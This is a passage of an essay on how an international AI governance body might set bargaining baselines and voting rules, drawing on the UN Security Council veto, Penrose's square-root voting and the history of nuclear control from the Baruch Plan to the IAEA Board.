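**The position before threats.** A more modest baseline keeps all existing inequalities and leaves out only what the parties do to gain leverage in the talks. A returns to 65, and Malawi keeps whatever access to chips and cloud services it already had. Applying this baseline requires telling threats from ordinary policy. The online essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses a rule under which each side picks its fallback strategy with the later settlement in mind, and suggests a test: such a fallback is suspect if a party chooses it to hurt the other side and would not otherwise want to act that way. An export ban would pass this test if Washington would keep it even with no talks planned, and would fail if Washington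 adopted it to win concessions. Governments can disguise the second kind of ban as the first, and they probably have both motives for most export controls. The baseline also accepts whatever coercion took place before the chosen date.

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) offers another way to construct a disagreement point. He points out that a party has a fixed fallback only if something protects that fallback from what happens in the negotiation. People who cannot agree can usually go home, because walls and social norms keep their homes safe. Critch would therefore look for the boundaries of living systems, which he says include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. If a physically strong boundary already separates the parties, each can retreat behind it. Otherwise, he looks for a social convention that protects the boundary,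 then asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect it from behind a veil of ignorance.

Critch's proposal would probably treat an embargo differently from sabotage. If the United States stops selling chips to Malawi, both countries stay within their borders, whereas a cyberattack on Malawi's power grid crosses a border. Critch also describes the danger of human extinction from AI as depending on whether the boundaries of bodies, minds, territories and cyberspace hold. A training run in Texas that endangered people in Malawi might therefore count as a violation, which would bring this baseline close to Gauthier's. But if physically strong boundaries come first, power still affects the baseline, since a state with a strong army can defend its border and Malawi may not be able to. The veil of ignorance removes that problem only by bringing in Rawls's moral theory. Vladimir Nesov added,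 in a comment on Critch's essay, that if talks fail, the parties may bargain again from worse fallbacks, with less respect for each other's boundaries, before they reach open conflict.

### Equal states or equal persons

A fair baseline does not settle how many votes each member should have. One vote per state gives people very unequal shares of a vote, though egalitarians often defend it by appealing to the equal worth of human beings. India has about 1.47 billion people and Tuvalu about 9,500, according to United Nations estimates, so each citizen of Tuvalu would have about 155,000 times as large a share of a vote as each citizen of India.

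Weighting votes by population removes this difference in vote weight, but the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that it goes too far. What matters to a citizen is her chance of deciding the outcome. To do that, her vote has to decide what her own country does, and her country's vote has to decide what the world body does. If N people vote independently, each as likely to vote yes as no, the chance that one of them decides a national majority is about √(2/πN). If everyone voted, that would be about 1 in 120 in Tuvalu and 1 in 48,000 in India. India has about 155,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, but an Indian voter is only about 390 times less likely to be decisive. To give citizens everywhere the same overall chance, each country's voting power should therefore be proportional to the square root of its population.

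| Voting rule | India's votes | United States' votes | Citizen's chance of being decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | about 390 times higher in Tuvalu |
| Square root of population | about 4.6% | about 2.2% | about equal |
| Population | about 18% | about 4% | about 390 times higher in India |

These figures cover the 193 members of the United Nations, and the last column assumes that a country's voting power roughly follows its share of the votes. Penrose's rule has had some political support. Poland pressed for a square-root system in the European Union in 2007 but failed to get it.

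Penrose's square-root rule assumes that people vote independently, as if by coin toss, but real voters influence each other. Coin tosses would split a large electorate almost exactly in half, but Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi showed in 2004 that large elections are close much less often than this model predicts. A voter's chance of being decisive therefore falls faster with population than Penrose assumed, which weakens the case for square roots and favours weights closer to population. The rule also assumes that citizens choose what their government does. China has no competitive national elections, so however many votes it had in a world body, its citizens would not gain the power that Penrose wanted to equalise.

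One could defend the equality of states as a principle in its own right. Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), argued against giving states moral standing by analogy with persons, because a person's claim to autonomy is basic, while a state's claim to be left alone depends on how just its institutions are. He also applied Rawls's original position to the world's population as a whole. Rawls disagreed, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he had representatives of peoples choose the principles of international conduct, treating those peoples as equals whatever their size. If a people's shared political life has value of its own, Tuvalu can reasonably ask for more protection than its population of 9,500 would justify by itself. It is less clear that Tuvalu needs an equal vote on Indian data centres, since guaranteed rights or a veto over what happens on its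 own territory might be enough.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue against the related idea that state consent is enough to make an international body legitimate. Many governments do not represent their people, and weak states may consent because staying out would hurt them too much. Buchanan and Keohane consider global democracy unachievable for now, so they propose a standard under which an institution should, among other things, avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and act consistently with its own aims and procedures. They also want the institution to be open enough for outsiders to check and contest what it does. Equal seats are neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI body to meet this standard.

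The moral equality of persons gives only indirect support to one vote per state. Equal seats may protect small countries from large ones, and diplomats already accept them elsewhere, but egalitarians have to weigh these practical advantages against the smaller say they give each person in a populous country.

### Bargaining over an AI system's specification

People also have to choose a baseline when they bargain over how a single AI system should behave. *Bargaining Over Bias*, a 2026 proposal, would have stakeholders negotiate how much disparity between groups a system may produce, how heavily to weigh harms and how much accuracy to give up. System designers now mostly set these values alone. The proposal's preferred protocol combines a median with Nash's rule, and its simulations measure success by the satisfaction of the stakeholders who negotiate, separately from the effects on the people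 subject to the system's decisions. If the disagreement point were whatever the designer would do alone, the designer would start with the same kind of advantage as bloc A.

In 2022 David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, published his Open Agency Architecture, a plan for using advanced AI only after formal checks against a detailed model of the world, with human stakeholders supplying preferences about the outcome. Dalrymple hoped that a formal account of boundaries, building on work by Critch and others, could provide minimum safety conditions. These would rule out some plans before bargaining began, but they would not set the disagreement point, which is what each stakeholder gets if bargaining fails. Dalrymple later set up the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. The programme sought research on collective decisions about safety specifications, including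 bargaining solutions for stakeholders with irreconcilable goals and different tolerance for risk. It presented the choice of solution as an open research question, which left the disagreement point open as well.

### A fair baseline that nobody can enforce

A realist can accept all the moral claims and still question whether they change the outcome. If A demands 69 and B would get only 10 without a deal, B will probably sign. Nobody can make A bargain from the position it would have had without threats, let alone from equal division. Even if Malawi's negotiators proved that their country deserves more, they could still end up with the same treaty.

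Even so, the parties can use the baseline to distinguish the concessions they owe from those they make only to get a signature. Suppose they regard the no-harm baseline as fair, which gives A 55, but A holds out for 69. B may be wise to concede the other 14, as a shopkeeper may be wise to pay protection money, without admitting that A has a right to it. This affects how the treaty should treat the concession later. If A received a veto only because of its compute, the others can ask for a clause that reviews the veto when A's share of compute falls. They can also refuse to accept the veto as a precedent for the next treaty.

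Concessions that are owed should be treated differently. If A's training runs put people in Malawi at risk, A owes them protection and should not be able to demand extra votes in return for warning them about an accident. The same reasoning can favour the powerful. If the body shuts down an American data centre that has harmed no one, as a precaution that benefits everybody, the owner may have a fair claim to compensation. The other members would then owe that money even if the United States could not make them pay.

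## The Security Council veto

The veto on the United Nations Security Council is the best-known concession to power in an international body. The Council can order sanctions and authorise war. Five of its fifteen members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent, and each can block any substantive decision. The other ten serve two-year terms and have no veto. The governments that agreed this rule in 1945 had seen the League of Nations lose its strongest members, and they hoped the veto would keep the United Nations together.

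### From the League of Nations to Yalta

The Council and Assembly of the League of Nations, founded after the First World War, normally needed the agreement of every member present. At the League's peak, this meant 58 possible vetoes in the Assembly, according to James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*. The League's founders intended the unanimity rule partly to reassure the American Senate, but the United States never joined. Republican senators objected to Article X, a pledge to protect every member's territory against aggression, because they thought it could commit the country to war without a vote of Congress.

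Other great powers joined the League and later left or were expelled. Japan blocked a Council resolution on its invasion of Manchuria in 1931 and quit in 1933 after the Assembly condemned it under a procedure that didn't count Japan's vote. Germany left the same year and Italy in 1937. The League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland. These losses only partly support the realist. Japan left after the others found a way to outvote it, but the United States objected to what the treaty required of it, even though the treaty gave it a veto.

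Planning for a successor to the League of Nations began during the Second World War. Under an American plan of December 1943, decisions on disputes and the use of force would have required either a three-quarters vote or the agreement of all the permanent members, and any party to a dispute would have had to abstain. The Soviet Union rejected the abstention rule and wanted a veto even over its own disputes. James argues that the political leaders of all four sponsoring powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China) wanted a veto in nearly all other cases and disagreed only about abstention. Popular accounts, by contrast, say that Stalin forced the veto on a reluctant Roosevelt.

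The Soviet Union had good reason to press the point, because it expected to have no friends on the Council, while Britain and the United States expected to have some. In the worked bargain, too, a veto over later decisions was worth most to a party that was likely to lose the votes. The negotiators met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between August and October 1944 but could not settle the matter. American leaders then began to see advantages in the Soviet position. In January 1945 Roosevelt worried about what would happen if the Council took up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico and the United States could not vote.

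Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin reached a compromise at Yalta in February. A party to a dispute would abstain when the Council voted on settling it peacefully, but a permanent member would keep its veto over sanctions and force, even when these were proposed against it.

### San Francisco

About fifty delegations met in San Francisco in April 1945 to finish the UN Charter. Many smaller states complained that the veto violated the sovereign equality that the great powers had proclaimed in 1943. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), some also warned that naming the permanent members in the Charter would make it hard for the organisation to adapt as power shifted. Their main spokesman, Australian foreign minister Herbert Evatt, accepted a veto over military action because the great powers would have to do the fighting. But he objected to a veto over the Council's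 attempts to mediate, which he called "a veto on a talking match".

The scope of the veto was unclear. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, reports that only Britain answered when New Zealand asked the sponsoring governments to explain it. The smaller states then submitted 23 written questions, which exposed a split among the sponsors. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, insisted that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. An American envoy raised this with Stalin in Moscow on 6 June, and Stalin gave way at once, calling the matter insignificant, so the great powers did not need everything they demanded.

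The sponsors refused to give up the veto itself, declaring jointly that the permanent members could not be expected to act on decisions they had not agreed to. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told the other delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also report "We tore up the charter!" He then ripped up his copy. In another exchange he remarked that the United States could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia.

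Evatt proposed an amendment to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. It needed a two-thirds majority, which he did not expect to get. In *Evatt to Chifley*, he predicted that "under great pressure most countries will yield and hope for improvement in the future". The amendment failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and five delegations absent. In a cable sent just after the vote, Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, listed New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba among his supporters. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, despite declaring support for Australia's general position. The committee approved the great powers' voting rule by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. Two years later, Evatt told a Harvard audience that there had been "plenty of hatchet-men around the committees" (The Harvard Crimson, 1947). Buchanan and Keohane's doubts about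 consent apply here, since many delegations seem to have accepted the voting rule because a UN without the great powers looked worse.

Even in 1945 the vetoes did not closely match leverage. James thinks only the vetoes of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were indispensable. France had at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat. Britain wanted France on the Council to counterbalance the Soviet Union in Europe, and the United States wanted China there to do the same in Asia.

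### What the rule requires

Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a decision can still pass if one of the five permanent members abstains or stays away, and the International Court of Justice described this practice in 1971 as generally accepted. A procedural decision needs any nine votes, and no member can veto it. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, a permanent member can veto a decision that it is, although the Council has not voted on such a disagreement since 1959.

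The veto matters because all UN members agree, under Article 25, to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, can generally only make recommendations on peace and security. Article 108 protects the veto, because amending the Charter requires the votes of two thirds of the Assembly's members and ratification by two thirds of member states, including all five permanent members.

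The Council originally had eleven members and needed seven votes to pass a proposal. An amendment that took effect in 1965 added four elected seats and raised the threshold to nine. Forethought attributes the supermajority to the insistence of the states without vetoes. The requirement partly protects those states, since any seven of the ten elected members can defeat a proposal by withholding their votes.

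### How much a veto adds to one vote

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power in 1954. If the fifteen members come out in support of a proposal one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose support first gives the proposal enough to pass. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the proportion of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

An elected member is pivotal only if it comes ninth and all five permanent members are among the first eight. The chance of coming ninth is 1/15. There are 3,003 ways to pick the first eight from the other fourteen members, and 84 of them consist of the five permanent members plus three of the nine remaining elected members. The index for an elected member is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.0019. The ten elected members have about 0.019 between them, which leaves 0.981 for the permanent five, or about 0.196 each. A permanent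 member casts one vote, as an elected member does, but is pivotal about 105 times as often.

The same calculation works for the Council before 1965 and for a hypothetical Council of 25 members with no new vetoes and a threshold of 14 votes.

| Council | Index of each permanent member | Index of each other member | All members without a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 members, 7 votes needed (before 1965) | 0.197 | 0.0022 | 1.3% |
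| 15 members, 9 votes needed (since 1965) | 0.196 | 0.0019 | 1.9% |
| 25 members, 14 votes needed (imagined) | 0.195 | 0.0012 | 2.4% |

Adding seats without vetoes changes the distribution of voting power very little. If an AI body gave small states more seats but kept a few vetoes, those states would mainly gain a chance to speak.

The index has limits as a guide to real influence. It gives France the same power as the United States, and it treats every order of support as equally likely, although China and Russia often vote together. It also combines the power to block a decision with the power to obtain one. A permanent member can block any substantive decision alone but needs eight other votes to pass a proposal.

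### Who stayed

All five permanent members are still in the UN after more than eighty years, a much better record than the League's. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council for several months in 1950 but came back. The realist prediction about participation holds, at least on the surface.

But India, Japan, Germany and Brazil have also stayed in the UN without a veto. Only Indonesia has ever announced its withdrawal, in 1965, and it returned the following year. Since nearly every state stays, the five permanent members' continued membership is weak evidence that they needed a veto to stay. It is more plausible that they needed one to join. Truman later wrote that no arrangement without a veto would have passed the Senate, which approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. Nobody tested his claim, but the Senate's rejection of the League makes it believable.

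The great powers won other concessions too, so the veto may not fully explain why they accepted the Charter. The Charter contained no pledge like Article X, which had alarmed the Senate. Britain and France kept their colonies out of the new UN trusteeship system. The Soviet Union got separate Assembly seats for Ukraine and Belarus, and a pro-Soviet government signed for Poland. James suggests that delegates weighed their position on the veto against these other matters, and that perhaps none of them wanted the whole final package.

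### Who obeyed

The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. By 7 April 2026, its five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). China and Russia jointly vetoed a proposal in September and Russia vetoed another in October, bringing the total to 323.

| Permanent member | Vetoes to the end of October 2026 | Of these, on new UN members | Since 1990 |
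|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 158 | 51 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These totals leave out two vetoes in private votes on the choice of a Secretary-General. They are also a poor measure of how much the veto prevents. A permanent member's no vote counts as a veto only if the proposal otherwise had enough votes to pass, as the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains. Sponsors also weaken or drop proposals they expect a permanent member to veto. Security Council Report calls this the pocket veto and lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan as places where the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action.

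The permanent members have used the veto to protect themselves and their allies. In December 1989 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a resolution condemning the American invasion of Panama. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. The United States has used most of its vetoes since 1970 to block decisions it considered harmful to Israel, and Russia has vetoed 18 proposals on Syria since 2011.

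The Council was able to back the use of force in Korea in 1950 because the Soviet Union was not there to veto it. The Soviet Union had begun a boycott in January because the government that had fled to Taiwan still held China's seat. When North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded the South in June, the Council recommended that members help repel the attack, and in July it asked them to place their forces under American command. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began vetoing again. The episode suggests that the veto normally stopped the Council from using force against a great power's ally.

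Permanent members did not always fully protect friendly states. Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten proposals on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. Yet they allowed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, and Britain accepted sanctions against the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s. These were the only two sanctions regimes the Council authorised during the Cold War. Both depended on the consent of states with strong economic or colonial ties to the targets, so a veto holder can sometimes decide that protecting a friendly state is no longer worthwhile.

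The best test of the permanent members' compliance is their duty to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of their own disputes. Security Council Report counts eight cases between 1946 and 1951 in which a Council member observed this duty, three of them by Britain. One scholar found 16 violations between 1952 and 1990, and observance has been very rare since 1960. When Russia vetoed a resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member raised the duty to abstain. The other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes in future disputes. The permanent members, who benefit most from the veto rule, stopped obeying the one limit it placed on them and had no reason to enforce it against each other.

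### Ways around the veto

The General Assembly responded to the Soviet return in 1950 with a resolution called Uniting for Peace. The resolution lets the Assembly take up a matter when a veto prevents the Council from acting, and recommend measures, including armed force. Nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, and no one can veto the referral because it is procedural. The Council has made eight such referrals, and the Assembly has used the procedure on its own initiative five times. But the Assembly has recommended force in this way only once, over Korea in 1951, and its recommendations are not binding.

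The Council used this procedure against Britain and France in 1956, after they had attacked Egypt together with Israel and vetoed calls for a ceasefire. It referred the matter to the Assembly by seven votes to two, and Britain and France could not block the referral. The Assembly called for a ceasefire, and British and French troops were out of Egypt by the end of December. The Assembly's vote made the two governments' isolation plain, but they withdrew largely because the United States, a stronger ally, withheld the financial support that Britain needed to defend the pound.

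In 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine, and it had no ally that could press it to withdraw. The Council then referred the matter to the General Assembly, which deplored the invasion and later recommended a register of the damage. The Council of Europe set one up in 2023. The register may help Ukraine claim compensation one day, but it did nothing to make Russia withdraw.

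In April 2022 the Assembly also adopted a rule proposed by Liechtenstein that requires it to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the matter. The United States, Britain and France were among the 83 sponsors. Permanent members do not have to explain their vetoes at these meetings, but so far all of them have spoken. There is no sign that the rule has made vetoes rarer. In 2024 permanent members vetoed seven proposals, the most since 1986. Voluntary pledges do not appear to have reduced vetoes either. A code of conduct on mass atrocities has the support of 130 member states, but France and Britain are the only permanent members among them, and neither has cast a veto since 1989.

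### When votes matter less than outside options

When a veto blocks the Council, a strong state can still act outside it. In the model in Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), if a superpower can credibly act alone or with allies, the other veto holders may accept a resolution they would otherwise have blocked, because a veto would no longer preserve the status quo.

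Suppose, hypothetically, that the Council has to choose how hard to press some government, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10. The United States wants 10 and Russia wants 3, and each dislikes an outcome more the further it is from its own choice. If the alternative is doing nothing, Russia will accept anything up to 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is. Now suppose the United States can act at strength 10 with its allies outside the Council, but finds this as bad as a resolution 3 points from its choice. Both countries would then prefer a resolution at 8 to outside action. The threat of outside action therefore makes Russia's veto less useful, even though the veto itself has not changed.

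Several events fit Voeten's argument. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without seeking Council authorization, which Russia and perhaps China would have vetoed. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 without the new resolution they had sought. Under a voting rule unchanged since 1965, permanent members vetoed only ten proposals in the 1990s, when American power was at its height, but 37 between 2015 and 2024. The low number in the 1990s may also reflect unusually good relations among the five permanent members, so it is only suggestive evidence.

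The veto matters more when only the Council can provide what a state wants. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American proposal to extend the UN mission in Western Sahara and make autonomy under Morocco the basis for talks. According to The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*, the proposal had 11 votes in favour and three abstentions, while Russia's own proposal to extend the mission unchanged won three votes. The mission's mandate then ran out. One disagreement was over whether the mission should still work towards a referendum on self-determination, as Deutschlandfunk's *UNO-Friedenseinsatz im Westsahara-Konflikt vor dem Aus* (2026) reported. The United States can keep supporting Morocco without the Council, but it cannot give its own observers the authority of a UN mission.

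Similarly, a veto over an AI body's decisions would probably be valuable if the body controlled something members could not get elsewhere, such as access to chips or recognised safety certificates. Other members' votes would restrain the United States much less if it could do without those things.

### Permanent seats in a changing world

The Charter names the five permanent members and still lists the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", which no longer exists. For 22 years after the Chinese revolution, the government on Taiwan held China's seat and veto while governing almost none of China. Neither India nor any African country has a permanent seat. Britain and France have kept theirs, although they have lost the empires that helped make them great powers.

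The drafters planned for a review. Truman told the closing session in San Francisco that changing conditions would require readjustments, and Article 109 put a conference to review the Charter on the Assembly's agenda after ten years. The conference has never met, and any changes it proposed would have needed ratification by all five permanent members. Similarly, if a compute-rich state is given a temporary veto, a later review will have little force if that state must approve the result. If the veto instead lapsed on a fixed date unless the members voted to renew it, the state that wanted to keep it would have to win that vote.

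Governments have discussed Council reform in a dedicated General Assembly forum since 2009. Proposals include adding permanent members, with or without a veto, and limiting or abolishing the veto. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, member states promised to intensify efforts to agree on the veto's future. In March 2026, Security Council Report still considered an amendment unlikely any time soon and expected the veto to remain unchanged for the foreseeable future.

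### Participation at the price of enforcement

The veto probably helped to bring the great powers in by ensuring that the Council could not be used against them. In an AI agreement, a veto over enforcement would have a very serious drawback, because it would shield American and Chinese data centres, as it shielded bloc A's in the worked bargain. The body could still act against operators elsewhere, unless one of the two governments chose to protect them. Bernard Baruch attacked the veto on similar grounds in 1946 when he presented the American plan for nuclear control, and a council made up only of the United States and China would face the same difficulty.

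Defenders of the veto answer that a Council able to discipline the great powers was never possible. Without the veto, they argue, there would have been no Council, or one that ordered its members into war with each other. Connally said in 1946 that any decision taken against the determined opposition of a permanent member would mean war. The Korean War gives this argument some support. The Council authorised an American-led force while the Soviet Union was absent, and by the end of 1950 that force was fighting Chinese troops.

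The defence of the veto is strong where enforcement would mean sending troops against a nuclear power. It is much weaker for monitoring and mediation, the "talking match" that Evatt wanted to keep free of the veto. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, ending its work. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a planned panel on Iran, which had 11 votes in favour and two abstentions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Neither panel could have started a war, since their role was to investigate and report. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by giving its inspectors a permanent mandate and letting them publish their findings without a vote, even if it kept a veto over penalties.

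An AI treaty could also change what happens when members disagree. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint would bring UN sanctions back unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help to restore them. A similar rule for data centres could require an operator to shut down once inspectors report a breach, unless the members vote otherwise. But great powers can resist such a rule. When Britain, France and Germany triggered the Iran mechanism in 2025, Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, but they refused to recognise them, and the rule could not make them apply the sanctions. After the veto of the expert panel on the sanctions, the United States said it would form its own panel and invite other countries to join, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

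## Nuclear control from the Baruch Plan to the ban treaty

Since 1946, governments have drawn up four arrangements for controlling nuclear technology, each with a different way of treating powerful states. The Baruch Plan would have let a majority punish any state, including a great power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves places on its Board for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology but gives every Board member one vote. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows five of its members to have nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, bans them for all its members, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

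### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several American presidents, presented his plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Baruch listed five offences, which Evatt reported to his government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. They included possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without the authority's licence. No great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for these offences.

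Much of the plan came from a March 1946 report that was mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The report relied on early warning. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so if a state seized the plants on its soil, the others would be alarmed well before it had a bomb and could turn to the plants on their own soil. Baruch added the penalties and the ban on vetoes. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the report, later wrote that the talk of punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. Some UN delegates had similar doubts and privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

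The Soviet Union could expect to lose almost any vote. With Poland, it had two of the twelve votes in the commission and two of the eleven on the Security Council, and its bloc had about six of the 51 original seats in the General Assembly. The new authority would also have decided by majority, and Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which favours the Soviet side, points out that the United States would have had that majority. All the great powers had defended the veto in San Francisco a year earlier. The United States, the strongest of them, now attacked it because a country with so many allies had little need for a veto, while the weaker Soviet Union had no other protection.

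Without a deal, the United States would keep its monopoly until someone else built a bomb. In 1944 the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme, expected it to last up to twenty. The Soviet Union, without a deal, would still have a large army in Europe and its own bomb project, helped by spies inside the American one. As that project advanced, the Soviet position without a deal would improve and the American one would get worse, so Stalin had good reason to wait. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

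The order of the steps also favoured the United States. The Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to stop its project and admit inspectors early on. If the arrangement then collapsed, only the United States would have atomic bombs. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed the opposite order in June, with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks coming first. This would have removed the American advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

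In December 1946 the commission adopted its first report, which included the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reports that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto. The commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union blocked them in the Security Council in 1948. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

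A realist would predict the Soviet refusal, since a state that expects to be outvoted has reason to reject a plan, though a veto might not have changed the decision. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The case also illustrates a problem with awarding votes by current capacity. If votes had depended on each state's stock of bombs in 1946, the Soviet Union would have had no vote, although no agreement could have worked without it.

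### Seats for the most advanced

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would spread civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The resulting agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957. It had no power over existing arsenals, so it was far easier for both superpowers to accept than the Baruch Plan.

All IAEA members meet once a year in a General Conference, but a smaller Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. Under Article VI of the agency's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials", meaning mainly uranium. If any of eight world regions has no member among those ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member, which normally brings the number of designated members to 13. The General Conference elects the other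 22 by region for two-year terms, and they cannot stand again immediately, whereas designated members can be chosen again every year.

This formula was controversial from the start. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history based on the agency's archives, Mayhew (2026) recounts how Belgium claimed seats for uranium producers as a right, arguing that the agency could not exist without them. (Most of Belgium's uranium came from the Congo, then its colony.) India's delegate feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. The first Board had ten members designated for their technology: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, then Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan for their regions.

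| Board rules in force from | Designated members | Elected members | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 52% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 35% |
| 1990 | 13 | 22 | 37% |
| Adopted in 1999, not yet in force | 18 | 25 | 42% |

Until 1973 the designated members also included three states chosen as uranium producers or suppliers of technical assistance. The designated members lost their majority that year, and none of the great powers left. The Soviet Union and its allies had opposed the change, warning that it might discourage states from joining the NPT, but the General Conference approved it by 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions. The fact that the great powers stayed is fairly weak evidence against the realist prediction, because they kept their guaranteed places and the Board could not order them to give up any warheads. The United States also had many allies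 among the elected members. West Germany and Italy, which had signed the NPT but not yet ratified it, gained designated seats in the same reform.

The Statute doesn't define "most advanced". By 1969, the American delegation was describing the designated members as "11 de facto permanent members". In 1977, because of apartheid, the Board replaced South Africa with Egypt as the most advanced state in Africa, although South Africa was well ahead and was secretly working on a bomb. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of dividing the seats, including by population, nuclear power, uranium output and financial contribution, and concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. In the 1990s a group of experts broadly agreed on the criteria but not on how much weight to give each. States drafting an AI agreement would face the same argument over chips, data centres, models and chip-making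 machines.

African states had particular trouble getting onto the Board. At the 1961 conference, members voted to create more seats for Africa and the Middle East but then failed to elect an African candidate. The Board let Ghana and Tunisia attend but not vote, which a few members called "second-class membership". Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, could not stand for election until 2025 because no regional group would admit it for some thirty years.

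The 1999 reform would enlarge the Board to 43. By 2025, 68 members had accepted it out of the 120 required, a threshold that rises as the agency gains members. Ninety per cent of those voting must also approve a list that assigns every member to a region, and Arab states have long objected to having Israel in theirs. No state can veto the reform, yet it has not taken effect after more than a quarter of a century. An AI body could likewise be unable to change its first seating plan, even without permanent members.

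### When the Board finds a breach

The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting. Under safeguards agreements, inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in civilian use. If the Board concludes that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the Security Council. No state can veto the Board's finding, but serious penalties depend on the Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

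The Board first used this power in earnest against Iraq in July 1991. Inspectors had visited Iraq's declared sites for years without discovering its secret enrichment programme, which came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The Board's vote added little to what the war had done, because the Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm and had kept sanctions in place.

In April 1993 the Board voted 28 to 2 that North Korea was in breach, after laboratory samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. China voted against. With China opposed to sanctions, the Council only urged North Korea to comply. North Korea left the IAEA the following year. In February 2003 the Board voted 31 to none to report North Korea to the Council again, but the Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until after North Korea tested a bomb in October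 2006.

The Board could not have found Iran in breach in June 2025 if Russia and China had held vetoes. In September 2005, 22 members voted that Iran was in breach, Venezuela voted against, and 12 members, including Russia and China, abstained. Russia and China supported reporting Iran to the Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, but this time Russia and China voted against.

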